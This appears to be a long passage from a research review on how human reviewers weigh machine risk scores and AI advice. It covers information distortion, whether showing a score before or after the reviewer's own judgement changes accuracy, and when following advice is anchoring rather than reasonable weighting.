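To measure distortion, researchers need to know how someone with no preference would rate the same information. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) describes a 1996 experiment in which people compared two restaurants and rated how far each piece of information favoured one over the other. The researchers then compared these ratings with a control group's. Distortion is the difference between the two ratings, and is positive when it favours the option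 the person currently prefers.

For example, suppose a control group rates the landlord's letter at 4 on a scale from 1 (sound application) to 9 (misstated application). A caseworker who already suspects a misstatement gives it 5.5, so her distortion is 1.5. A colleague who thinks the application is sound gives it 3, so his distortion is 1. If he gave it 5, his distortion would be −1, because his rating would differ from the control group's in the direction opposite to his view.

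Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo applied this approach to trials. According to the American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001), 126 students read a mock civil case and 122 read a criminal one. Before reading, they watched a 20-minute court video with instructions not to form hasty opinions. After each item, they rated which side it favoured, marked the verdict they were leaning towards and said how confident they were that it would win. Another 148 people from the jury pool at a Wisconsin courthouse did the same task.

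About 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors distorted the evidence towards the verdict that was ahead at the time. Random variation around the control ratings would make about half of the people appear to do so even without any real distortion, so the amount of distortion is more informative than these percentages. It was about twice as large among the prospective jurors as among the students, and it grew with confidence in the leading verdict. The court's warning evidently did not prevent it.

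### Distortion with only one option

Jurors and restaurant-goers compare two sides, and distortion might come from wanting to separate them. A caseworker usually judges one application at a time. Bond and colleagues studied judgments of a single option by asking 118 students to imagine that an aunt had given them $150 to buy a personal digital assistant, a small handheld computer. The students read about six features, one per page. The description of its functions was favourable and the $199 price was unfavourable. The other four features had been rated neutral in earlier tests.

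Half of the students read about the functions first and the price fifth. For the other half, those two features changed places.

| Measure | Favourable feature first | Unfavourable feature first |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards buying after one feature | 44% | 22% |
| Average rating of the four neutral features (1 to 9) | 6.06 | 4.86 |
| Rating of the price (1 to 9) | 5.02 | 4.06 |
| Would buy after all six features | 48% | 22% |

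Students who began with the functions rated the neutral features more favourably and were more than twice as likely to buy. They rated even a price $49 over budget just above the middle of the scale. The experimenters chose which feature came first, so differences in taste cannot explain the pattern.

The result conflicts with the belief-adjustment model. The series was short, the evidence was mixed and the students answered questions after each feature, and the model predicts recency under those conditions. Bond and colleagues asked students which decision was ahead, as if it were a horse race, and how much they would bet on it, whereas Qiao and Lagnado asked for a probability and for the likelihood of each item under guilt and innocence. Naming a leader may strengthen a preference, while thinking about likelihoods may direct attention to the item itself. Neither study tested this comparison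 directly, and their materials differed in other ways too.

In a second experiment, students formed their own leanings. Fifty-four students each assessed four scholarship applicants on six attributes. Half decided whether to award the scholarship, and half rated the applicant. The first group gave later attributes an average score of 6.42 out of 9 when leaning towards an award and 5.10 when leaning against it. In the second group, the averages were 6.61 and 4.77.

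This evidence is weaker than it looks. Bond and colleagues had no control group and measured distortion relative to 5, the middle of the scale. In the group that made awards, students who leaned against an applicant rated later attributes almost exactly at 5, so nearly all the measured distortion came from students who leaned in favour. If the applicants were good on the whole, some of those high ratings were deserved. Students who rate everything generously would also tend to lean in favour from the start, so their high ratings later need not be a result of that leaning.

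The third experiment is more relevant to machine scores because it used numbers. Participants valued a gamble after learning its probability and prize, and Bond and colleagues report that their early leaning again affected how they judged the later information. A figure such as a 70% risk is hard to misread, but a caseworker still has to decide whether 70% is alarming.

### Two errors that can cancel out

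We can express the strength of distortion in the same terms as the other errors. Suppose a reader overstates by a factor of 1.5 how much each new likelihood ratio favours her current leaning. She starts from even odds and sees one item with a ratio of 4, in favour of a misstatement, and one with a ratio of 1/4, against it.

| How she revises her belief | In favour, then against | Against, then in favour |
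|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 50% |
| Belief-adjustment model | 32% | 68% |
| Square root of the current odds | 33% | 67% |
| Distortion by a factor of 1.5 | 60% | 40% |

People can make both kinds of error at once. If the reader takes the square root of her current odds and also distorts each new item by a factor of 2, she ends at 50% in both orders. An experimenter would find no order effect and might conclude that she had weighed the evidence well. Some of the studies above may have found no order effect for this reason. Researchers could not tell from final judgements alone, but they could use item ratings from a control group to measure the distortion separately.

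*An ACT-R Model of Order Effects* mentions a different approach, which borrows the mathematics of quantum physics because that mathematics allows the order of two operations to matter. In 2011, Trueblood and Busemeyer found that such a model described sequential belief updating better than several competitors. To choose a remedy, however, an agency needs to know whether its staff neglect the earlier documents or misread the later ones, and a better fit to the final numbers would not show this.

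### A score at the start or the end of the file

The experiments above vary the order of documents, words and testimony. Experiments that vary the position of a machine score need separate treatment, but the results above still suggest what to expect. Recency effects are most likely when reviewers record a probability after each of a few items, the items conflict strongly, and the last one is hard to explain away. Primacy effects are more likely when reviewers give one judgement after a long or simple series, or when they commit to a leaning early and the later items are open to interpretation.

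When a score arrives after a provisional judgement, the caseworker weighs the evidence in two steps, the file and then the score, even if the file is long. If the documents have left her belief at 0.2 and a high score counts as +0.6, her belief rises to 0.68 under the belief-adjustment model, although two equally strong and opposite pieces of evidence should return it to 0.5. Distortion has the opposite effect, because she may read the score in the light of a file she already finds reassuring. If she knows that the system often flags people who have recently moved house, and this applicant has just moved, she can attribute the high score to the move. But if the score comes with a second bank account she had overlooked, she has no such explanation, and the late score may count for too much.

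Her provisional judgement could itself strengthen the resistance. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a study in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict that affected their final one. Recording a probability commits a reviewer less visibly than ticking "pay" or "investigate", so the form's wording may influence which effect is stronger.

A reviewer who sees the score before any other information may adopt it as her opening view. She will then tend to read ambiguous documents as support for it. Clear documents that contradict the score can have the opposite effect, since an official letter ruling out the suspected misstatement will stand out more against a high score than it would on its own. Showing the score early should therefore do the most harm in files with many ambiguous documents, which are also the files where an office most wants human review.

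The effect of the score's position also depends on the number of documents. Suppose the caseworker treats each item as an estimate of risk and moves her own estimate a quarter of the way towards it. A score that comes last makes up 25% of her final estimate. If it comes first and she adopts it outright, it makes up 75% after one document, 32% after four and 24% after five. The score therefore has more influence at the start if there are four documents or fewer, and more at the end if there are five or more, unless her attention fades as she reads. If she began with a view of her own, such as the office's usual rate of misstatement, an early score would move her only a quarter of the way, and after four documents it would make up 8% of her estimate.

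## Showing the machine score before or after the reviewer's own judgement

Researchers have also compared showing people the machine's output before they commit to an answer with showing it only afterwards. People tend to agree with the machine more when they see its output first, whether or not it is right. The effect on their final accuracy is smaller and varies between experiments.

### Radiologists and a red triangle

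The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues is especially useful because the participants were professionals doing something close to their own job. They were 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An image classifier, older and much narrower than today's language models, assigned every finding a confidence score and marked those scoring at least 60% with a red triangle.

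Eleven of the radiologists saw this output together with the image. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could change their answers. The experiment therefore compares seeing the output during the examination with seeing it afterwards. Nobody had to look at the output before the image, so showing it first might have had a stronger effect.

Final diagnoses matched the machine on 91% of findings with simultaneous display and on 89% with later display. Overall agreement is a poor measure here because the machine flagged only 11% of the findings, so a radiologist who marked nothing would also have matched it on 89%. On the flagged findings, which are a better measure, radiologists marked 71% as present when they saw the triangles from the start and 65% when they saw them later. This difference was significant only at the looser 10% level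 the researchers had chosen (p = 0.07).

Clearer evidence comes from findings close to the 60% line. A finding with a confidence of 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one with 59%, but only the first gets a triangle. If radiologists mark findings just above the line much more often than those just below it, they are probably responding to the triangle. The probability of marking a finding jumped by 0.24 at the line with simultaneous display and by 0.11 with later display. Some of the 0.11 is probably unrelated to the triangles, because the radiologists in that group made their diagnoses before they saw any and then changed very few. The difference between the two jumps, 0.13, is a better estimate of what early display added.

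Seeing the machine's flags early had little effect on how often radiologists marked findings that need immediate medical care. They marked 67% of these flagged findings when they saw the flags before making their own judgement and 65% when they saw them after. For less critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical diagnoses. The researchers compared critical and less critical findings only after seeing the main results, so the difference needs to be tested in a new study.

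The radiologists were about equally accurate with simultaneous and later display, getting 91% and 90% of findings right, while the machine alone got 94% right. A reading counted as right if it matched the majority view of the 10 to 13 experts who had labelled each image earlier. These figures overstate the skill of both the radiologists and the machine, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%. The table is more informative because it separates cases where the machine was right from cases where it was wrong. It covers the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least.

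| Radiologists' accuracy | Output shown with the image | Output shown afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| When the machine was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the machine was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Showing the machine score first seems to have helped reviewers slightly when the score was right and hurt them slightly when it was wrong. The differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the estimates.

Recording a provisional diagnosis did not noticeably slow the radiologists down. The median time per image was 152 seconds with simultaneous display and 139 seconds with later display, although individual radiologists varied so much that a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The group that saw the output later still felt more slowed down by the machine than the other group did. They found it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% for the group that saw it immediately.

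The experiment had 19 participants, too few to support firm conclusions. The researchers estimated that it had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement. The radiologists saw only one image per animal, had no medical history, and knew their answers would not affect any treatment.

### Defendants and a fictitious machine

In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi assesses the risk that prison inmates will reoffend, and an official confirms or changes each assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which officials disagreed with the system only 3.2% of the time, and reports two experiments on the same sequence of steps.

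In one of them, 150 Spanish adults judged three criminal cases. For each case, they first read seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. Half then saw an assessment from a supposed AI system, confirmed or changed it, and finally gave their own judgement with the assessment off the screen. The other half gave their own judgement before seeing the assessment and confirming or changing it. The experimenters had made up the assessments, which agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last.

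| Participants who were right | Own judgement first | Assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, when the assessment was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgement in both cases where the assessment was right | 35% | 63% |
| Decision with a wrong assessment on the screen | 43% | 34% |

The 66% is from people who had not yet seen the wrong assessment and the 37% is from people who had, so the difference shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that recording a view beforehand prevents it. Once the people who had judged first saw the assessment, the share who were right fell from 66% to 43%, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group. Comparing the last answer that each group gave, 43% against 37%, also adds little support for judgement-first review.

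Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the wrong answer, and 58 were right. Since the only options were a high, medium or low probability of guilt, the remaining 67 must have chosen medium. The wrong assessment mostly made people unsure. A caseworker who reacts the same way might set a sound application aside for more checks, which is a milder mistake than refusing it but still makes the applicant wait.

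The other experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, nine cases and clearer statements. The assessment was wrong in three cases, and participants now rated guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the assessment to guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who had not yet seen the assessment and 28 among people who had. When the statements pointed to guilt and the assessment to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71, respectively. Correct assessments made no significant difference.

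Agudo and colleagues take this as a sign that correct advice helps less than one might expect. But the statements were so clear that people were already close to the right answer, so correct advice could add little. A correct score could help much more on harder files. As in the smaller experiment, the order made no difference to decisions made with a wrong assessment on the screen. About 31% of the people who had judged first were right in all three of those cases, compared with 30% of the others.

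### Earlier experiments on answering first

Two well-known experiments with older systems gave more encouraging results. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to estimate the probability that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. According to Agudo and colleagues, people who gave one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's estimate first or never saw it. Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. They also mention a similar 2021 experiment, by Fogliato and other colleagues, in which the order affected neither anchoring nor accuracy.

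Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with something that tasted similar but contained less. When the machine's suggestion was wrong, people who had answered before seeing it did better and followed it less often than people who had seen it first. Both groups still followed some wrong suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues think that answering first makes people reason about the problem instead of looking for a quick reason to accept the suggestion.

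That explanation depends on people working on the first answer. Someone who knows that a machine's answer is coming may enter a rough guess without much thought. The radiologists in the two-step workflow don't seem to have done this, since they changed almost nothing after seeing the output and were still about as accurate as the other group.

### Language models as a first or second opinion

Unlike a risk score, which is a single number, a language model can give reasons and answer questions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed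 next steps.

One group of physicians gave the case to the model and saw its analysis before writing their own. The other group first wrote their answers using ordinary sources such as Google, then gave the model the case and their answers. The model returned its own analysis and a comparison with their answers, which the physicians could then keep or revise.

Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of seeing the opinion second to 8 points in favour of seeing it first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

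The other physicians also received different advice, so we cannot conclude that they clung to their first answers. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but it often failed to do so. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), describes a check of 58 cases. When the model was given a physician's answers, its own list contained all three of that physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it was given none, its list contained all three diagnoses from a physician who had worked on the same case only 3% of the time.

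A physician who reads such a list may feel reassured that the model agrees, although part of the agreement comes from her own answer, which the model was given. A conventional risk score doesn't have this problem because it is the same whenever the caseworker looks at it. An office that uses a language model could avoid the problem by generating the model's analysis before the caseworker enters a view and showing it afterwards. Everett and colleagues did not test that arrangement, so their trial cannot show how much of the 8.9-point gap came from the order in which the physicians worked.

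Another experiment with physicians favoured the opposite order. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses and received AI advice with the clinical information, after an initial diagnosis, or not at all. Accuracy was highest when the advice came after an initial diagnosis and lowest without advice. Physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice examined the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted them, rather than sticking to their first diagnosis. Thinking aloud may have encouraged this, because people may reason more carefully when they have to explain themselves than they do in ordinary work.

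### How accuracy decides which order is better

Some of these conflicts are to be expected. If seeing the score first makes reviewers agree with the machine more, it will help where the machine is usually right and hurt where it is often wrong. The order matters mainly when the machine and the reviewer would otherwise disagree.

Suppose the caseworker judges 80% of applications correctly on her own. The machine also labels each application as sound or misstated, and its mistakes are independent of hers. In a score-first workflow, when the two would disagree, she goes along with the machine in 60% of the cases where it is right and in 40% of the cases where it is wrong. In a judgement-first workflow, she changes her answer in 30% of the cases where it is right and in 10% of the cases where it is wrong. These acceptance rates are invented. Her final accuracy is

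80% + (acceptance of right output × share of cases where only the machine is right) − (acceptance of wrong output × share of cases where only she is right)

If the machine is right 90% of the time and the reviewer alone is right 80% of the time, only the machine is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and only the reviewer is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. With score-first review, she gains 60% of the first group and loses 40% of the second, so her accuracy is 80 + 0.6 × 18 − 0.4 × 8 = 87.6%.

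| Machine's accuracy | Only the machine is right | Only the caseworker is right | Final accuracy, score-first | Final accuracy, judgement-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 8% | 87.6% | 84.6% |
| 70% | 14% | 24% | 78.8% | 81.8% |

Score-first review is 3 points ahead of judgement-first review with the better machine and 3 points behind with the worse one. With the worse machine, score-first review also leaves the caseworker below her unaided 80%. Judgement-first review improves on that 80% with either machine, but its gain with the better machine is about two fifths smaller than the 7.6 points she could have gained by seeing the score first.

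In this example, showing the score first raises acceptance by 30 percentage points whether the machine is right or wrong. When the increase is the same in both cases, the advantage of showing the score first is the increase multiplied by the difference between the machine's accuracy and the reviewer's, here 0.3 × (90 − 80) = 3 points. The two orders perform equally well when the machine and the reviewer are equally accurate. This holds even if they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, because overlapping mistakes reduce the number of cases where only the machine is right and the number where only the reviewer is right by the same amount.

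However, the increase need not be equal. Suppose that forming her own view makes the caseworker better at recognising good advice, as *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* suggests. Judgement-first review works as before, but when she sees the score first, she accepts 40% of the output that would correct her and 40% of the output that would mislead her. If the machine is right 90% of the time, score-first review is 84.0% accurate, slightly below the 84.6% for judgement-first review. Score-first review would be more accurate only if the machine were right more than about 92% of the time.

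The radiologists' results lean the other way. Seeing the output early raised their accuracy by 2 points when the machine was right and lowered it by 4 points when it was wrong. At those rates, showing the output early raises overall accuracy if the machine is right more than two thirds of the time. At the machine's 94% accuracy across all findings, the gain would be about 1.6 points. These estimates rest on small differences between small groups, so the break-even point could easily be higher or lower.

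*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper on teams making predictions, directly tests the trade-off by varying both the timing of the advice and the quality of the algorithm. Teams that got advice early adopted it more readily and so made better decisions, but they also put less effort into working out the structure of the problem together. When the algorithm was poor, this combination reduced their performance.

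The trade-off may also explain a result in *The Devil's Advocate*, an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. Judging first helped on cases of medium difficulty but could reduce performance on difficult ones. *The Devil's Advocate* argues that experts resist when the machine contradicts a decision they have recorded, because the contradiction threatens their professional identity. But the same pattern could appear without any threat if physicians err most on difficult cases and the machine's advice would help most there. Distinguishing the two explanations would require data on the accuracy of the machine and of the unaided physicians at each level of difficulty.

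*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found larger benefits when clinicians looked at the case and the machine's output together than when they judged first. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. Both results make sense if the machines were mostly more accurate than the clinicians, especially the junior ones. But if most of the studies used only one order, the difference between orders could also come from differences in the machines, diseases and clinicians studied.

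Where the machine is much better than the reviewer, most of the lost accuracy comes from good advice that reviewers don't take. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases with a language model's help and in 37.2% without it. The model, GPT-5, did so in 77.1% on its own. Correct first answers rarely became wrong after physicians saw the model's suggestions, so protecting physicians from bad advice would have gained little.

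Showing the machine score first can raise average accuracy while making decisions worse for the applicants most affected by the order. Suppose the machine is right on 93% of ordinary applications and 63% of unusual ones, and one application in ten is unusual, so its overall accuracy is 90%. If the caseworker is right 80% of the time on both kinds, and showing the score first raises acceptance of the machine's recommendations by 30 percentage points, accuracy rises by 3.9 points on ordinary applications and falls by 5.1 on unusual ones, for an overall gain of 3 points.

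To use this arithmetic, an office must know how accurate its staff and its machine are. A score-first workflow makes that harder to find out, because it leaves no record of what the caseworker would have decided alone.

Telling reviewers how often the machine is wrong might also change how much of its advice they accept. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a planned experiment that will vary both these warnings and the order of advice in a forecasting task modelled on aviation, but it reports no results.

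### Why people seldom revise a provisional judgement

The eight radiologists who diagnosed first made 10,560 provisional judgements and changed 70, about 5% of the judgements that conflicted with the machine. The low rate surprised Fogliato and colleagues, and it looks like stubbornness.

Most of the radiologists' rejections of the machine's flags may have been good judgement. Of the 1,320 findings in the set, the experts judged 91 to be present, and the machine flagged about 145. The average radiologist in this group missed about 15 of the 91 and rejected about 50 flags. Even if the machine had flagged every missed finding, only about 15 of the 50 rejections would have been mistakes. The radiologists could have caught a few more findings by revising more often, but accepting every flag would have led to more errors.

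The radiologists were also much more willing to add a finding than to withdraw one. The published rates imply that they accepted roughly one in ten of the machine's flags they had first disagreed with, but withdrew only about one in forty of the findings they had marked and the machine had not. One possible reason is that a red triangle attracts attention, while nothing on the screen shows that the machine has left a finding unflagged. The radiologists may also have thought it worse to miss something than to report too much.

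Fogliato and colleagues point to the burden of interruption. To revise, a reviewer has to reopen an analysis she has just finished, and the radiologists often spent little time on the output once they had revealed it. Some participants complained that wrong flags added a step or sent them looking for something that wasn't there. This effort is still to come, so a reviewer with no attachment to her first answer would also take it into account.

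The default answer on the screen may matter as well. A radiologist who did nothing after revealing the output kept her own diagnosis. Agudo and colleagues' participants had to confirm or change the machine's assessment, so they started from the machine's answer even when they had just given their own. That may be one reason so many of them abandoned correct judgements while the radiologists held on to theirs. Another possible reason is that the radiologists were experts, while the other participants were laypeople judging invented crimes. An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only which answer stands if the reviewer does nothing.

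Confidence may also have played a part. When radiologists had marked a critical finding that the machine did not flag, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases with simultaneous display and 9% with later display. Examining the image alone first may have made them more confident, or they may have given the machine's later output little thought. The estimates are too uncertain to strongly support either explanation.

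Sunk effort, commitment, anchoring and information distortion could each make a reviewer slow to revise a judgement. These experiments don't isolate a sunk cost effect, because none of them varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

Measuring how long reviewers worked before seeing the machine score would not show whether sunk cost makes them keep their own judgement. If those who worked longer revised less, the cause could be either the care they took or reluctance to see their work go to waste.

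The language-model trial at least shows that spending more time on a case does not always make people hold on to their answers. Physicians in the second-opinion group spent over eleven minutes on an average case, including the time with the model, while the radiologists typically spent two or three minutes on an image. Yet the physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps changed in 64 of 146 cases (44%), rising in 52 and falling in 12. The radiologists' 70 changes can have affected at most 22% of their 320 image reviews. The physicians received a critique of their reasoning, whereas the radiologists saw only confidence figures and triangles. The content of the machine's feedback may therefore matter more than the time people have already spent, although the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

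## Anchoring and reasonable use of advice

Physicians who changed their answers after a language model's critique usually improved them, so most of the changes reflected learning. But researchers often treat movement towards a machine's output as a sign of anchoring. To distinguish anchoring from learning, they need some idea of how far the reviewer should have moved.

Anchoring bias is easy to identify when the anchor carries no information. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. As Collins (2025) recounts in the blog post *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, people who saw 10 estimated 25% and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel's number was irrelevant to the question, so the whole difference was bias. A machine's estimate is usually informative,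 so it is usually reasonable to give it some weight.

### How much weight a machine deserves

Suppose a reviewer and a machine both estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The best weight on the machine is the reviewer's error variance (the square of the standard deviation) divided by the sum of both variances:

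best weight = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_m²)

Bates and Granger introduced this method for pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). If the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the machine's 5, the weight on the machine's prediction is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. A reviewer who thinks 40% and sees a prediction of 70% should therefore estimate 64%. Errors in the combined estimate have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, a little better than the machine alone.

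Even if a reviewer follows this rule perfectly, her revised estimate will be further from the truth than her first one in one case out of four, given these standard deviations and normally distributed errors. A less accurate estimate in an individual case is therefore not evidence of bias.

The rule applies to estimates of a quantity. It doesn't apply directly to probabilities that start from a common base rate, which is why a weight of 1.4 was correct in the earlier caseworker example.

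Errors are often shared, because the reviewer and the machine look at the same material. If c is the covariance of their errors (the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations), the rule becomes

best weight = (σ_r² − c) / (σ_r² + σ_m² − 2c)

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the general version for any number of forecasts. With standard deviations of 10 and 5, the results are:

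| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the machine | Standard deviation of the combined error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 4.5 |

When the reviewer and the algorithm share errors, more of the weight should go to whichever is more accurate. If both are equally accurate, the best weight on the algorithm's estimate stays at 0.5, but combining the two estimates helps less. A weight above 1 makes sense when the two tend to err in the same direction and the reviewer errs by more. For example, if her estimate is well below the algorithm's, both are probably too low, so the final estimate should be higher than the algorithm's.

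Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model shared errors as the result of shared evidence. Suppose every document gives an equally noisy reading, the machine averages four documents and the reviewer has one. If her document is a fifth one, the best estimate averages all five, so the machine's average gets four fifths of the weight. If her document is one of the machine's four, the machine has already counted it and its average should get all the weight. This second case is the row in the table with a correlation of 0.5.

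A reviewer who doesn't notice the overlap and still gives the machine's estimate a weight of 0.8 counts her own document twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Her errors then have a standard deviation of 5.3, slightly worse than the machine's. Using the machine's estimate can even make her less accurate than she would be alone. If she has read four documents and the machine has read just one of them, she should ignore its estimate. Giving it a weight of 0.2, which would be right for an independent source, raises the standard deviation of her errors from 5 to 5.3.

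### Pathologists and tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each expert's assisted estimate from the machine's prediction and the expert's own unaided estimate two weeks earlier. The experts' own estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the machine's predictions 0.44. Without time pressure the weights were 0.57 and 0.41, and with a ten-second countdown they were 0.50 and 0.48.

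The researchers count any systematic shift towards the prediction as anchoring, so learning from an excellent machine would count too. They also point out that the shift exceeds the roughly 30% that people typically move towards advice, but the same paper cites 50% as the rational figure for independent advice, which is right only if both sources are equally accurate. With independent errors, the weight the experts gave the machine would be ideal if its typical error was about 12% larger than theirs. If the machine was more accurate than that, they gave it too little weight. Some experts consistently outperformed the machine and others did worse, so no single weight was right for all of them.

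The greater weight the experts gave the machine under time pressure may also have been reasonable. They raised its share of the total weight from 0.42 without the countdown to 0.49 with it. Their unaided estimates missed the true percentage by 13.6 points on average without the countdown and by 15.3 with it. That loss of accuracy would justify raising the machine's share to about 0.48, if the experts weighted the machine correctly when they had time and its errors were independent of theirs and no larger on the timed images.

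The weights may exaggerate the machine's influence, because the experts made a fresh estimate in the second session. Their first estimates and the machine's predictions both correlate with the true percentage, so the statistical model would give the predictions some weight even if the experts had never seen them. The experts probably did use the predictions, since their average error fell by two to three points, although practice could have contributed to the drop.

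In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, the prediction was wrong and the judgement changed from correct to wrong. In another 29, the prediction was correct and the judgement changed from wrong to correct. A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a type of DNA test. Estimates close to that threshold could have crossed it by chance.

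The study can show that the machine's predictions influenced the experts, but it can't show an order effect. Every expert worked alone before seeing the predictions, so the study can't show whether the predictions would have had more or less influence if they had come first.

### A model described as 85% accurate

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. The workers saw ten facts about each student and a simple model's prediction. The researchers told them the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples that matched this figure, but its real accuracy on new students was 66.5%. The researchers also reversed eight correct predictions among the 36 test cases, so only 58% of the predictions the workers saw were right.

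Participants had between 10 and 25 seconds for each student. They disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that extra time reduces anchoring.

A second experiment, with 479 people, included a group that never saw the model's predictions. When the model was wrong and had low confidence, this group was right 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 44% in the groups that saw the predictions. Rastogi and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring bias.

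Collins objects that it was reasonable for participants to follow a model they had been told was 85% accurate, especially after the training examples confirmed it. They could have avoided all harm from its mistakes only by ignoring it, which would also have lost them its help when it was right. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 61% to 62% in every group, with or without the model.

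A calculation supports him. Suppose a participant is right 62% of the time on her own, passes and fails are equally common, and her errors are independent of the model's. When she disagrees with a model that is right 85% of the time, the odds that the model is right are 0.85 × 0.38 to 0.15 × 0.62, which is a probability of 78%, so she should usually accept its answer. If the model is really right 60% of the time, as in the second experiment, the probability is 48%, and switching is slightly worse than keeping her own answer. The false accuracy figure is enough to explain why a sensible person would follow the model too often.

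Rastogi and colleagues argue that the false accuracy figure is realistic because models often perform worse on new cases than on the data used to build them. The experiment is therefore relevant to an office whose staff rely on an outdated accuracy figure, but it shows that the office misinformed them, not that they reasoned badly.

Advice can influence people even when they know it is worthless. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, told participants in four experiments that the advice was useless, and they still moved towards it. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for deliberate use of the advice. Some of the agreement in the student experiments could therefore come from anchoring, in addition to justified trust.

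The student experiments can't show how much of people's agreement with the model is due to anchoring. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as giving the model's output more weight than Bayes' rule would, but they measure how often people agree with it, and justified trust also increases agreement. Participants were also given a false figure for the model's accuracy. If some had been told the true accuracy and still followed the model more often than that accuracy justified, the false figure could not be the reason.

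Collins thinks the more common mistake is to give machines too little weight. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both now old language models. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the models only about a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule would. People can therefore give advice too little weight even when it strongly influences their answers.

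It is harder to judge whether people use advice reasonably when they know nothing about the machine's reliability. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) argues that in this case Bayes' rule gives no single right answer without further assumptions. In the study, 377 people estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. Participants moved most when the recommendation contradicted a confident first view. Bayes' rule with a fixed likelihood ratio implies the opposite. A ratio of 3 moves a belief of 50% to 75%, but a belief of 5% only to 14%.

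The pattern also appeared among participants who had learned how accurate the AI was. People would produce roughly this pattern if they moved a fixed share of the way towards the advice, as they might when averaging two estimates of a quantity. A caseworker who does this with a risk score could overreact to it on the files she is surest about and underreact on those she is unsure about.

### Following a recommendation without believing it

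A reviewer may also follow an algorithm's recommendation because disagreeing is risky for her. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who faces an extra penalty when she departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. She might be a judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice, or a doctor who skips a recommended test.

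Suppose investigating a sound application costs 1 unit and paying a misstated one costs 3. The caseworker should pay if the risk of a misstatement is at most 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%. Now suppose the machine recommends an investigation, and she expects blame worth another 2 units if she pays a misstated application against that advice. She will then pay only if the risk is at most 1 / (1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. If she puts the risk at 20% after considering the recommendation, she will investigate an application that she thinks the office should pay.

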